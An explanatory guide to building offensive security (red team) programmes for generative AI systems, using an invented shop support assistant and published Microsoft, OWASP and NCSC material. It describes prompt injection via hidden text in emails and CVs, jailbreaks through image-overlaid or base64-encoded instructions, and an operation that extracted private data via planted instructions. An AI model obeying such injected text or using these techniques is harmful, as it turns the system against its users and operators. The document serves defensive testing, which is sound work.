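# Building an Offensive Security Programme for Generative AI Systems

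## Generative AI systems and the practice of attacking one's own software

A generative AI system is a product built around a model that produces text, images, audio or code. The term includes everything the developers connect to that model, including ordinary software, data stores and permissions to act. Offensive security means attacking one's own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before an outsider does. Organisations have done this to their websites and networks for decades. Some now also do it to their generative AI systems through an AI red team, a group that tests the organisation's own products by acting as attackers and sometimes as ordinary users.

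### The parts of a generative AI system

Most of these systems are built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on everything in the model's input. The company that sells the product often does not run the model. It may have trained its own or adapted someone else's, or it may send every request to an outside provider. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) points out that a secure, well-tested model from a provider does not guarantee the security of the system around it.

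Developers steer the model through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on tone, tasks and prohibitions. Users normally don't see it. When a user sends a message, the software joins it to the system prompt and passes both to the model as one string of text, with no separate channel for the developer's instructions.

An LLM's training data will not contain a company's current returns policy, so many systems add retrieval, which fetches documents and puts them into the model's input. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), divides retrieval into five layers. Software first takes in the documents and extracts their text. It then splits the text into chunks and indexes them, usually by turning each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software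 looks for the closest chunks and should leave out any that the person has no right to see. It then inserts the chosen chunks into the input, and finally the model produces an answer. A keyword search can find nothing, but a search by closeness of meaning always returns something, however far-fetched, as the software developer Simon Willison observed in *Prompt injection* (2025), a collection of blog posts.

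A system becomes an agent when it can take actions through tools such as email, a database or a payment service. The model still only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a short request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and input values. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. Some systems also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions and adds them to later inputs. Guardrails, which are filters or classifiers, check what enters or leaves the model. The system also includes the software that any online product needs, such as login pages, databases and logs.

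According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), early generative AI products were largely standalone tools, whereas today's applications often combine several models with external tools, data sources and services.

### A customer-support assistant

Take an invented online shop whose support assistant reads incoming emails, searches a knowledge base and can issue refunds. Its design is unremarkable.

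| Part | What it contains or does | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An LLM that an outside provider runs | The shop sends it text over the internet |
| System prompt | Tone, tasks, and the rules on refunds and privacy | The product team (the developers who build and maintain the assistant) writes it |
| Mailbox | Every message to the support address, with attachments | Anyone with an email account can write to it |
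| Knowledge base | Help articles, product manuals, the returns policy, internal notes | Support staff edit it; the assistant can read all of it |
| Customer records | Names, addresses, order histories | The assistant can read every customer's record |
| Memory | Short notes on each customer's earlier cases | The assistant writes and rereads them |
| Tools | Search the knowledge base, look up an order, send an email, issue a refund | Refunds of up to $100 need no human approval |
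| Guardrails | A classifier on incoming messages, a filter on outgoing replies | The product team sets them |

The payment service enforces the $100 limit and sends anything larger to a member of staff. Two other rules exist only as sentences in the system prompt: the assistant should discuss an order only with the customer who placed it, and it should refund only what the returns policy allows.

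Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The mail software hands the message to the classifier, which lets it through. The software then searches the knowledge base, finds passages on damaged goods, and loads the notes on this customer from memory. It joins the system prompt, the passages, the notes and the email into a single input and sends that to the provider. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup, adds the record to the input and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request for a $40 refund. The payment service finds the sum under the limit and pays. A third call produces the reply, the outgoing filter checks it, and the mail software sends it without an employee having seen any of these steps.

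### How organisations test ordinary software

Long before generative AI, companies had several ways to look for weaknesses in their own products. The cheapest is code scanning, in which a program searches source code for patterns that often cause problems. One classic target is SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and if a website inserts the contents of a search box directly into a query, a visitor can type text that the database will run as a command. A scanner can flag the line of code where this happens. After every change to the code, it lists suspect lines, which a developer then has to check for false alarms.

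In a penetration test, people from inside or outside the company search a defined system for exploitable weaknesses within a limited time. Their report describes each weakness, the steps to reproduce it, its consequences and usually a suggested repair. For the full conventional method, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends SP 800-115, a technical guide from the US standards agency NIST.

A red team exercise starts from an attacker's goal, such as stealing the credentials of an administrator who controls a company's network. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) describes the traditional kind as a simulated attack on an organisation's defences across all its IT assets. The testers gather information, get a first foothold, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and finally take data out. At the end, the organisation learns whether the testers reached the goal, what route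 they took, and whether the defenders noticed.

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses under published rules. Reports arrive irregularly, and nothing guarantees that anyone has looked at a given part of the product. Bounties are attractive because a wide range of people take part. In its July 2026 post *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft credits independent researchers with routinely finding risks that vendors alone would miss.

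All of these methods apply to the shop's assistant. The program that opens email attachments and the search service behind the knowledge base can have flaws like any other software. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore includes conventional penetration testing as one of three strategies for testing AI systems. The second is to check that the model still performs to specification, which can reveal tampering with its training. The third is to simulate attacks on the model's behaviour. The shop needs this third kind of test to learn what its assistant does when an email contains instructions, because repairing every flaw in the code would not show that.

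### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the system, and indirect if it arrives in a document, an email or a web page that the system processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to approve the CV for interview. The software puts the CV into the same input as the recruiter's instructions, so the model may act on the hidden text.

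Willison chose the name in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, since in both cases a developer joins trusted text to untrusted text. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. This fix doesn't work for an LLM, which has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. On this view, it is prudent to assume that an attacker who can get text into the input can directly use any tool the model can call. For the shop, that would mean assuming that anyone who can send an email can use the refund tool.

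A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. The person who types a jailbreak usually wants the output. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, and the victim is the user or the company that runs the system. Willison argued in March 2024 that the most common risk from jailbreaks was an embarrassing screenshot, while the damage from prompt injection depends on what the application can do: a translation app might answer in pirate slang, but an assistant with access to email might forward confidential sales figures to a stranger.

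Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in practice. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a prompt injection that overrides it can also serve as a jailbreak. People also use the terms inconsistently. The Japan AI Safety Institute illustrates direct prompt injection with a user who talks a model out of its ban on writing phishing emails, which many people would call a jailbreak. Pillar Security, a security vendor, says in its blog post *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction matters to anyone buying protection. Willison warns that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through a polite instruction to forward some email.

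Prompt injection ranks first in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, as it did in the previous two. OWASP (2026) says it based the edition's research on thousands of real security incidents. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded prompt injection incidents, so the ranking seems to reflect practitioners' judgement of the danger more than a count of losses. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency next. Excessive agency means giving a system more freedom to act than is safe.

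In October 2025, Meta published a rule of thumb for spotting dangerous designs, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent that works without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The shop's assistant has all three. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system. An agent without that property can act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. On that reading, a refund tool is sensitive even if the agent can't read customer records.

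### The origin of AI red teams

The phrase "red team" comes from the Cold War. As Ray recounts in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 feature for Microsoft, the US Defense Department ran simulations in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Cybersecurity specialists later borrowed the term.

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 under Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and staffed it with cybersecurity experts. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that, before turning to generative AI, the team worked on traditional security flaws and on evasion attacks against classical machine-learning models, which sort or score their inputs. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misjudges it. In a well-known laboratory case, a change too slight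 for people to notice made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which connected an LLM to a search engine. Microsoft wrote that August that dozens of security and responsible-AI specialists had spent hundreds of hours probing the product before its release. Other testers had already examined the underlying model, GPT-4, separately. The remit of Microsoft's testing team grew with the products. By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, and Microsoft counts more than 100 operations in 2025 alone. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much safer the products became.

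### Security impacts and harmful content

The wider remit added a second kind of failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues separate security impacts, such as stolen data or malicious code running on a company's machines, from the generation of illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. One of their examples of a security impact resembles the shop's case. A scammer emails someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise messages, and hidden text in the email makes the assistant put a malicious link in the summary. If the user clicks the link, it might install malware or send data to the scammer.

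A generative AI system can produce harmful content even when nobody is attacking it. For example, a shop's AI assistant can reply callously to a customer who writes to cancel a dead relative's order. Microsoft's testers therefore also play ordinary users.

Programmes differ on whether one team should look for both security flaws and social harms. At Microsoft, researchers who studied the social harms of generative models at first worked separately from Siva Kumar's security group, but the two later merged. Siva Kumar told Ray that the aim was to see all of a system's risks in one place before it reaches a customer. In January 2025 Microsoft described its team as one of the first in the industry to cover both. OWASP accepts that separate teams may divide the work, since people who understand bias and toxic language seldom also understand backdoors and ways around access controls. It also asks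 everyone involved in a new programme to agree on scope at the start, because colleagues who know red teaming from conventional security may not expect it to cover offensive replies.

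## How testing generative AI differs from ordinary application testing

An experienced website tester could start work on the shop's support assistant immediately and find real flaws in the ordinary software around its model. The model is less familiar, and it affects how much a single test result proves and what a developer can do about that result.

### Outputs that vary between runs

An LLM gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same email can therefore get a refund one day and a refusal the next, even though nobody has changed the system. In a SQL injection test, the database either runs the visitor's text as a command or doesn't, and repeating the test normally gives the same result. TechTargetジャパン's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026), a Japanese trade article, draws this contrast in its account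 of a talk by Jason Ross, a product security specialist at Salesforce. Ross, who has spent about four years red teaming generative AI, advises testers to probe how the model behaves instead of hunting for one particular bug.

A failed attempt therefore proves little. Suppose an attack on the shop works once in twenty tries. A tester who tries it once will probably see it fail and move on, while a fraudster can keep sending the same email. Testers need to repeat each attack and report how many times they tried it and how many times it succeeded. Even then, the success rate may differ from one session to the next, as Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*.

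Variation also causes problems when testers report their findings. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports from outsiders. Some vendors, including Meta, cited poor reproducibility as a reason for refusing certain AI reports. A tester can still report that an attack worked in 14 of 50 attempts, and a developer who repeats the test should get a broadly similar count if the model and its settings have stayed the same. An SC Media explainer therefore overstates the problem when it claims that varying outputs make reproducible exploits impossible under standard methods.

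### Instructions and data in one input

On the shop's order page, the parameterised query that prevents SQL injection might read `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`. The database fixes the command's structure before it receives the visitor's text, which replaces the question mark, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as an email address to look up. David C notes that other well-known flaws have the same root cause. In cross-site scripting, a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser, and in a buffer overflow, input spills into memory where the computer may run it as part of the program. Good repairs for these flaws also strictly separate data from instructions.

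An LLM has no equivalent of the question mark in a parameterised SQL query, which marks where data goes and keeps it separate from instructions. Developers can mark a customer's email as untrusted, train the model to give priority to their own instructions, or try to detect attacks in the input. These measures lower the chance of a successful attack, but in David C's view they all impose this distinction on a technology that doesn't contain it. Blocking known phrases is an especially poor defence, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

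David C calls comparing prompt injection with SQL injection dangerous because many security professionals with a background in web applications assume that the two work alike. David C suggests thinking instead of a "confused deputy", an old security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The shop's assistant can issue refunds and a stranger with an email account can't, so the stranger tries to get the assistant to issue one. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to ask whether an LLM suits the job at all.

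A tester can largely rule out SQL injection by confirming in the code that the shop's developers use parameterised queries everywhere, but no equivalent check exists for prompt injection. The tester has to list every source of text that can reach the model, including attachments, help articles, notes in memory and tool results, and work out which tools an instruction from each source could trigger. If fifty attempts through the mailbox fail, the report should still state what a successful one could reach. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give early warning of one. The tester can therefore also find out whether anyone at the shop noticed the failed attempts.

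### Failures that are hard to explain

When a website leaks data, a tester can often trace the leak to a specific mistake, such as an unchecked input or a wrongly set access rule. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts such isolated mistakes with the failures of AI models, which may appear only in rare situations and which even specialists struggle to explain. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same difficulty from Microsoft's operations. When a tester finds a prompt that draws out a harmful response, it may be unclear why it worked or which other prompts would also work.

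In one case, testers examined a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused when they typed a request for help with something illegal, but it often complied when they overlaid the malicious instructions as text on an image. They found this by trying various techniques, since there was no faulty line of code to look for.

After a first success, much of a tester's work is therefore experimentation. If an email gets the shop's assistant to issue an improper refund, the tester can change the wording, then change the language, then move the text into an attachment, and record which changes make the attack fail. A developer who knows only that one email worked may block that email and leave the assistant open to variations of it.

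Changing the model can also invalidate earlier test results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models can often interpret instructions in encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, while smaller models may not. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. If the shop's provider switches to a more capable model, an attack that used to fail may start to work, even though the shop hasn't changed its own code.

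A finding has to record exactly what the tester attacked. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts about how AI flaws are reported. Developers told them that "Claude", for example, could mean any of several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, an API or another company's product. Developers need to know the version and how the user reached the model to repair a flaw, but most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box.

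The contrast with ordinary software is limited because, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, closed-source programs and outside services can be opaque too. A penetration tester without the source code also has to reason from inputs and outputs, though someone else can usually open the code and find the mistake.

### Weaknesses with no complete fix

A penetration test usually leads to repairs, many of them small code changes, and a retest confirms that they worked. Many known weaknesses of AI models can't be fixed this way. Researchers have studied altered images, like the panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon, for more than a decade, and Sinha and colleagues judge that they have made little progress against them. For language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt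 will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find.

The realistic aim, then, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. Microsoft's team worked towards this by repeatedly attacking and repairing the Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, which developers never eliminated but now largely contain. David C's argument gives some reason to doubt the parallel, because current LLMs lack the boundary between data and instructions that computers can enforce in memory. In both accounts, some weaknesses will remain after repair.

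Cybersecurity has met this problem before. Sinha and colleagues give two examples:

- Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors that can let one program infer another's secrets. No general patch exists.
- The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design, but too much depends on it for anyone to replace it.

In such cases engineers patch the particular exploits they can, make attacks more expensive and add further layers of protection.

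Security professionals already use two catalogues. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of weakness, such as SQL injection, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products. Sinha and colleagues propose similar records for AI, in which an unfixable weakness counts as a class and each exploitable instance of it gets its own record.

At the shop, indirect prompt injection would be a class that stays open for as long as the assistant uses an LLM. One record under it might be that a stranger's email can trigger a $90 refund without approval. Another might be that text in a product manual can make the assistant email one customer's address to someone else. The product team can close the refund record by requiring a person to approve every refund, even though the model is still as easy to mislead. Keeping records this way makes it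 harder to declare prompt injection solved after one repair, or to dismiss a serious report as a problem everyone knows models have.

The proposal does not define what counts as a separate instance. Ten wordings of the same malicious email could be recorded as ten instances or one. Counting by entry route and consequence seems more useful than counting by wording, because a developer can block a route or limit a consequence but cannot block every possible wording.

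### Harm without an attacker

Security tests normally assume an adversary with a goal. For generative AI, this leaves a possibly serious gap, because such tests can miss harm to users who have no bad intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone works to extract it, yet most safety research assumes bad intent.

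Their test of an image generator shows how different this work can be from ordinary application testing. The team wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes without stating anyone's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. There was no attack to detect, and this kind of bias can be found only by counting across many pictures, because a single picture of a male boss with a female secretary would be unremarkable.

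The team has also held long conversations with a chatbot while playing a user in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one. It is hard to decide what counts as a failure in these tests. Everyone recognises a stolen customer database as a breach, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a reply to a grieving person was cold or merely brief. Microsoft's testers have worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour and rank the possible harms by severity. The shop would need a modest version of these guidelines, agreed before testing begins, because otherwise a report of a callous reply may lead to an argument about taste.

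Testers usually save evidence of what they find, but if an image model produces child sexual abuse material, keeping or submitting the output may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems offer guidance on this. Before a team starts testing image or video models, it has to know where to refer such cases.

### The outdated video component

Much of ordinary application testing carries over unchanged. In one Microsoft operation, for example, the testers targeted a product that used generative AI to process video. They began by scanning the services behind it and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for reading and converting video.

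The old version of FFmpeg allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a company's server to send requests that the outsider couldn't send directly, such as requests to machines that accept traffic only from inside the company's network. The testers uploaded a malicious playlist, a file that normally lists where to find the pieces of a video, and watched the service's responses for details of internal resources. A real attacker could have used the flaw to reach those resources and gain higher privileges. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

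The model had no part in this flaw, and a tester who only typed prompts into the product could have worked for weeks without finding it. The team's report was also precise in a way that findings about models often aren't. The team named a component and a weakness numbered in the CWE catalogue, and the developers could act on both. For the model that followed instructions in images, the team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training, which developers can't fix by updating one component. Microsoft chose the FFmpeg case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such flaws are in AI products, but it does show that testing the model can't replace testing the product.

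Bullwinkel and colleagues mention another flaw outside the model. Researchers reconstructed encrypted responses from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, as they travelled over the network. Only a safer way of transmitting the text could fix this flaw.

Other attacks need both kinds of skill. In one operation, Microsoft's team used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script to call those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The testers went through reconnaissance, exploitation and theft in much the usual order because their target was a model inside a system that could run code. SC Media's explainer claims that AI red teaming can't follow the usual sequence of reconnaissance,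 scanning and exploitation because nothing in an AI model corresponds to gaining control of a computer, which may be true of a model on its own.

The term "AI red teaming" sometimes hides this. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises a narrow use of the term that covers only attacks through prompts. It reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to red teaming in cybersecurity. *AI Red Teaming*, from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, treats the practice as one part of software testing and evaluation, a field with more than four decades of experience, and urges AI evaluators to build on that experience instead of starting over.

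### A branch of cybersecurity or a separate field

Whether an organisation treats AI red teaming as part of cybersecurity affects who runs the tests, which procedures they follow and where the findings go. Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. Their main argument is that a red team imitates attackers, who take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves AI. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, therefore does not imitate a real attacker. They add that components which are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and that proper controls can secure a system even when some of its parts are insecure.

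They also argue that extending cyber red teaming to AI should be cheaper and faster than building the same capabilities again. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, methods for modelling likely attackers, and shared collections of tools. They have also absorbed large changes before, including the spread of the internet and cloud services.

Sinha and colleagues use a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming as evidence that the two communities work separately. The review compared which stages of an engagement each paper covered. The cyber papers covered more stages, but none mentioned an attack on an AI component, whereas all the AI papers did. None of the AI papers reported preliminary agreements with the system's owner, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software.

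That pattern in the literature is striking, but it is weaker evidence about practice. Researchers who publish a new jailbreak have little reason to describe how they negotiated access, and many had no owner to negotiate with. Papers are presumably also counted as AI red teaming because they attack an AI component. Microsoft's FFmpeg operation, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in January 2025, included scanning and the exploitation of ordinary software, so at least one large AI red team does what the AI papers in the review leave out. Six of the seven people who wrote the position paper also worked on the review, so the comparison isn't an independent check on their argument.

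The other side argues that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own institutions. The dispute centres on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, trace some 30 years of this practice in cybersecurity, argue that it offers no precedent for judging flaws in machine-learning models, and propose a parallel process for AI. Others want dedicated centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, or separate bug bounties with different rules.

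Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, extends the argument to staffing and calls it inadequate and potentially dangerous to hand AI risks to existing security teams. Peterson offers little evidence for this claim and is a marketing manager at TrojAI, which sells AI security. The Carnegie Mellon side also has an interest, because several of its members work at the university's Software Engineering Institute. The institute is home to CERT, which has long coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities and might be displaced by separate AI centres.

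Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities of AI systems do not differ in kind from those of other software, even if the systems themselves do. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which describes new failure modes and unfixable weaknesses at length. Their argument from the attacker's point of view is stronger, but it covers only harm caused by an attacker, so it gives no particular reason to have a security team test, for example, whether an image generator draws every secretary as a woman.

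### What companies accept through existing channels

Companies' policies offer a partial test of both positions. Of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Thirty-three bug bounties accepted AI vulnerabilities and published what they paid. Twenty of them used the same scale as for ordinary flaws, so AI flaws can evidently earn rewards without a separate bounty. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

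Whether a flaw is in scope under vendors' policies depends heavily on what kind of flaw it is. The table shows how many times the policies put some common kinds in or out of scope.

| Kind of AI flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
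| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, which supports Sinha and colleagues. The reports they mostly reject tend to concern what the model says, and the case for a separate reporting route is stronger for these. Google, for example, says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It has a dedicated channel for reports of abuse risks. The numbers are small, and a company may not follow its stated policy when it handles a report.

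Coordination between companies looks weak under either arrangement. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same one. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A researcher whose discovery affects several companies has to fill in a different form for each, and the forms in the survey range from 7 to 53 fields.

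Sinha and colleagues cited earlier work led by Longpre as an example of calls for separate AI disclosure centres. *FLARE-AI*, a later paper by Longpre and colleagues that two CERT staff co-wrote, takes a middle course. It introduces an AI-specific reporting form that covers both security flaws and harms that involve no attacker. Reporters state early on whether anyone has already suffered harm and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. They can then send a single standardised report to several developers, AI incident databases and established bodies such as CERT, in a format designed to work with CVE and CWE. Security researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or better coordination.

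## The team's mandate, staff and rules of engagement

An AI red team needs written authority before it attacks anything, whether or not it belongs to the security department. Without permission, even an employee who breaks into a company system may be committing a crime. The team also needs to know in advance who decides what happens when a finding threatens a launch date. Management can settle these matters in a charter, a short document that sets out the team's powers for as long as the programme runs. Separate rules of engagement cover the details of each test.

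### What the charter has to settle

At the online shop, the testers would do better to report to a head of security or risk, who has less to lose from a late launch than the head of customer support. The head of customer support owns the assistant and probably understands it best, but would have to judge findings that might delay their own project. The charter should also name someone more senior whom the testers can approach if their manager doesn't act on a serious finding.

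The charter should let the team test any of the organisation's AI systems in a test environment without asking for permission. Otherwise, a busy product team can delay a test indefinitely by not replying. Testing live systems requires more care, such as giving advance notice to the people who run them. The shop can't authorise attacks on systems that belong to someone else, including those of the outside provider that runs its model.

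Management can let the team advise on releases, give it a veto, or require a named executive to accept any serious open risk in writing. Advice is easy to ignore. A veto makes testers responsible for a commercial decision they see only part of, and product teams that fear it may hide things. Written acceptance seems the best default. If a stranger's email can trigger a $90 refund, the head of support may still launch the assistant with a daily cap on refunds, but there will be a record of who decided and what they knew.

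Developers need the exact steps of an attack, while most executives need only its consequences. A full report shouldn't circulate widely, because anyone who reads it could use it to repeat the attack. But the testers should be able to send it to the agreed readers without first getting the product team to approve the wording.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

The best evidence for writing these powers down is *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 people involved in red teaming generative AI in China. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. The participants were five university researchers, five red teamers inside organisations, three engineers who also did red teaming, two testers from outsourcing firms, a product manager and an outside expert on risk.

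Ren and colleagues identified three organisational obstacles. They trace one of them, resistance, largely to timing. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release, when any deep flaw means expensive rework. One tester said that on the fifth day of a test the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team, working on weather prediction software, generated fake disaster reports and paused the sensors that fed the system. Managers at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

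They use "mediocrity" to mean testing that aims only to meet the regulator's minimum. The risk expert tested a government chatbot by trying to get it to reproduce entries from a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender and the safest company would sacrifice customer experience.

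The remaining obstacle is inertia, which arises when testers know the defences too well. A university researcher explained that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. Inertia can also arise when experts take the place of users. Psychologists advised one company on an AI therapy product, but its users found the standard questionnaires confusing or irritating when an AI delivered them.

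Seventeen interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. The participants were young, more than half had under a year of red teaming experience, and recruiting through acquaintances tends to find people with similar experiences. Ren and colleagues heard about the conflicts only from the testers, not from the managers. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation, so a European company's checklist would look different. But launch deadlines and managers who dislike bad news exist everywhere, so I expect resistance to generalise better than the other two.

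### A separate team, embedded specialists or bought-in testers

An organisation can set up a separate AI team, add AI specialists to the red team it already has, or buy testing from outside.

| Arrangement | Independence | Knowledge of the product | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI team | Depends on the reporting line; long familiarity with developers may dull it | Deep, and it grows with each test | Permanent salaries, which only a steady supply of AI products justifies |
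| AI specialists in the existing red team | Usually inherits that team's distance from developers | Strong on the company's networks and software; knowledge of the models rests on a few people | Lower, because the team shares tools and procedures |
| Bought-in testing | Outside the hierarchy, but dependent on the client for further work | Little at the start, so staff must brief the testers | A fee for each assessment |

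Microsoft has a separate team, while Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is part of cybersecurity, which favours embedded specialists. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* prices outside testing at $25,000 for basic automated tests and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Forrester, an analyst firm that sells advice on choosing these services, also warns that buyers often leave infrastructure untested to save money, so a low quote may cover little beyond the model.

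Outside testers are less independent than they look. Two testers told Ren and colleagues that their superiors wanted the defenders to win, and both worked for outsourcing firms. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on its client, so the charter should protect hired testers as well as employees.

An organisation with only one AI assistant can hardly keep a separate team busy. It could instead train one of its security staff in AI testing, buy a full assessment before launch, and have that employee work alongside the vendor. The employee would then know enough to repeat the important tests after the vendor leaves.

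### Choosing a vendor

In February 2026 OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, which aims to help buyers tell serious testing from packaged jailbreak prompts. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include reproducible attacks that run over several messages, custom tests that turn up new findings, and human checks on anything severe. Buyers should be wary of vendors who claim complete coverage, offer one-click testing, or pass off stock jailbreak collections as their own work. A vendor who examines only the model's text and not its tool calls would miss the shop's main risk.

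The criteria also cover how the vendor handles data. A buyer should get specific answers on how long the vendor keeps prompts and outputs, who can read them, and whether other model providers receive them. The vendor should also explain how it calculates severity scores and how someone else could reproduce the result.

usd, in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), objects to the way the document divides AI systems into simple and advanced ones, because even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The shop's assistant illustrates the problem: it looks like an ordinary customer-service chatbot, but it can pay out money. usd also thinks that the criteria give too much prominence to automated tools and too little to the surrounding software. The company sells penetration tests by human experts, so it has an interest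 in both of these complaints, though the FFmpeg case supports the one about surrounding software.

A buyer can test a vendor's claims by asking for an anonymised report from a similar job. For the shop, a useful report would trace an attack from a malicious email to an unwanted action and include a log of the failed attempts.

### Skills and when to call on them

From the first day, every engagement needs someone who knows application security. A machine-learning specialist is most useful when an attack works and nobody can explain why, when the provider changes the model, or when the company trains its own. The company may need one for only a few days a year.

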